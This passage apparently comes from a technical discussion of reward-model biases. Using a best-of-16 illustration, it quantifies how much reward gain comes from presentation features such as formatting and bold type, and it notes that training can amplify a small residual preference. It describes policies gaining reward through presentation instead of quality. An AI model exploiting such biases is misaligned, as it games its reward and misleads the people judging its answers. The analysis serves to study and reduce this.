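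Removing one presentation bias still leaves a policy able to gain from others. In the earlier illustration of picking the best of 16 answers, suppose that the reward includes quality, with a standard deviation of 1, and three independent presentation features, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The three features together account for 43% of the gain in reward. Removing one raises the improvement in quality from 1.34 standard deviations to 1.45, but the other two features still account for 33% of the gain in reward.

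Training can also amplify a small remaining preference, as it did with Zhang and colleagues' reward model trained without formatted answers. That model's win rate for bold type was only 57.5%, close to the 50.5% to 56% for the two-output models. A score near 50% is therefore promising, but training may still increase a policy's use of formatting.
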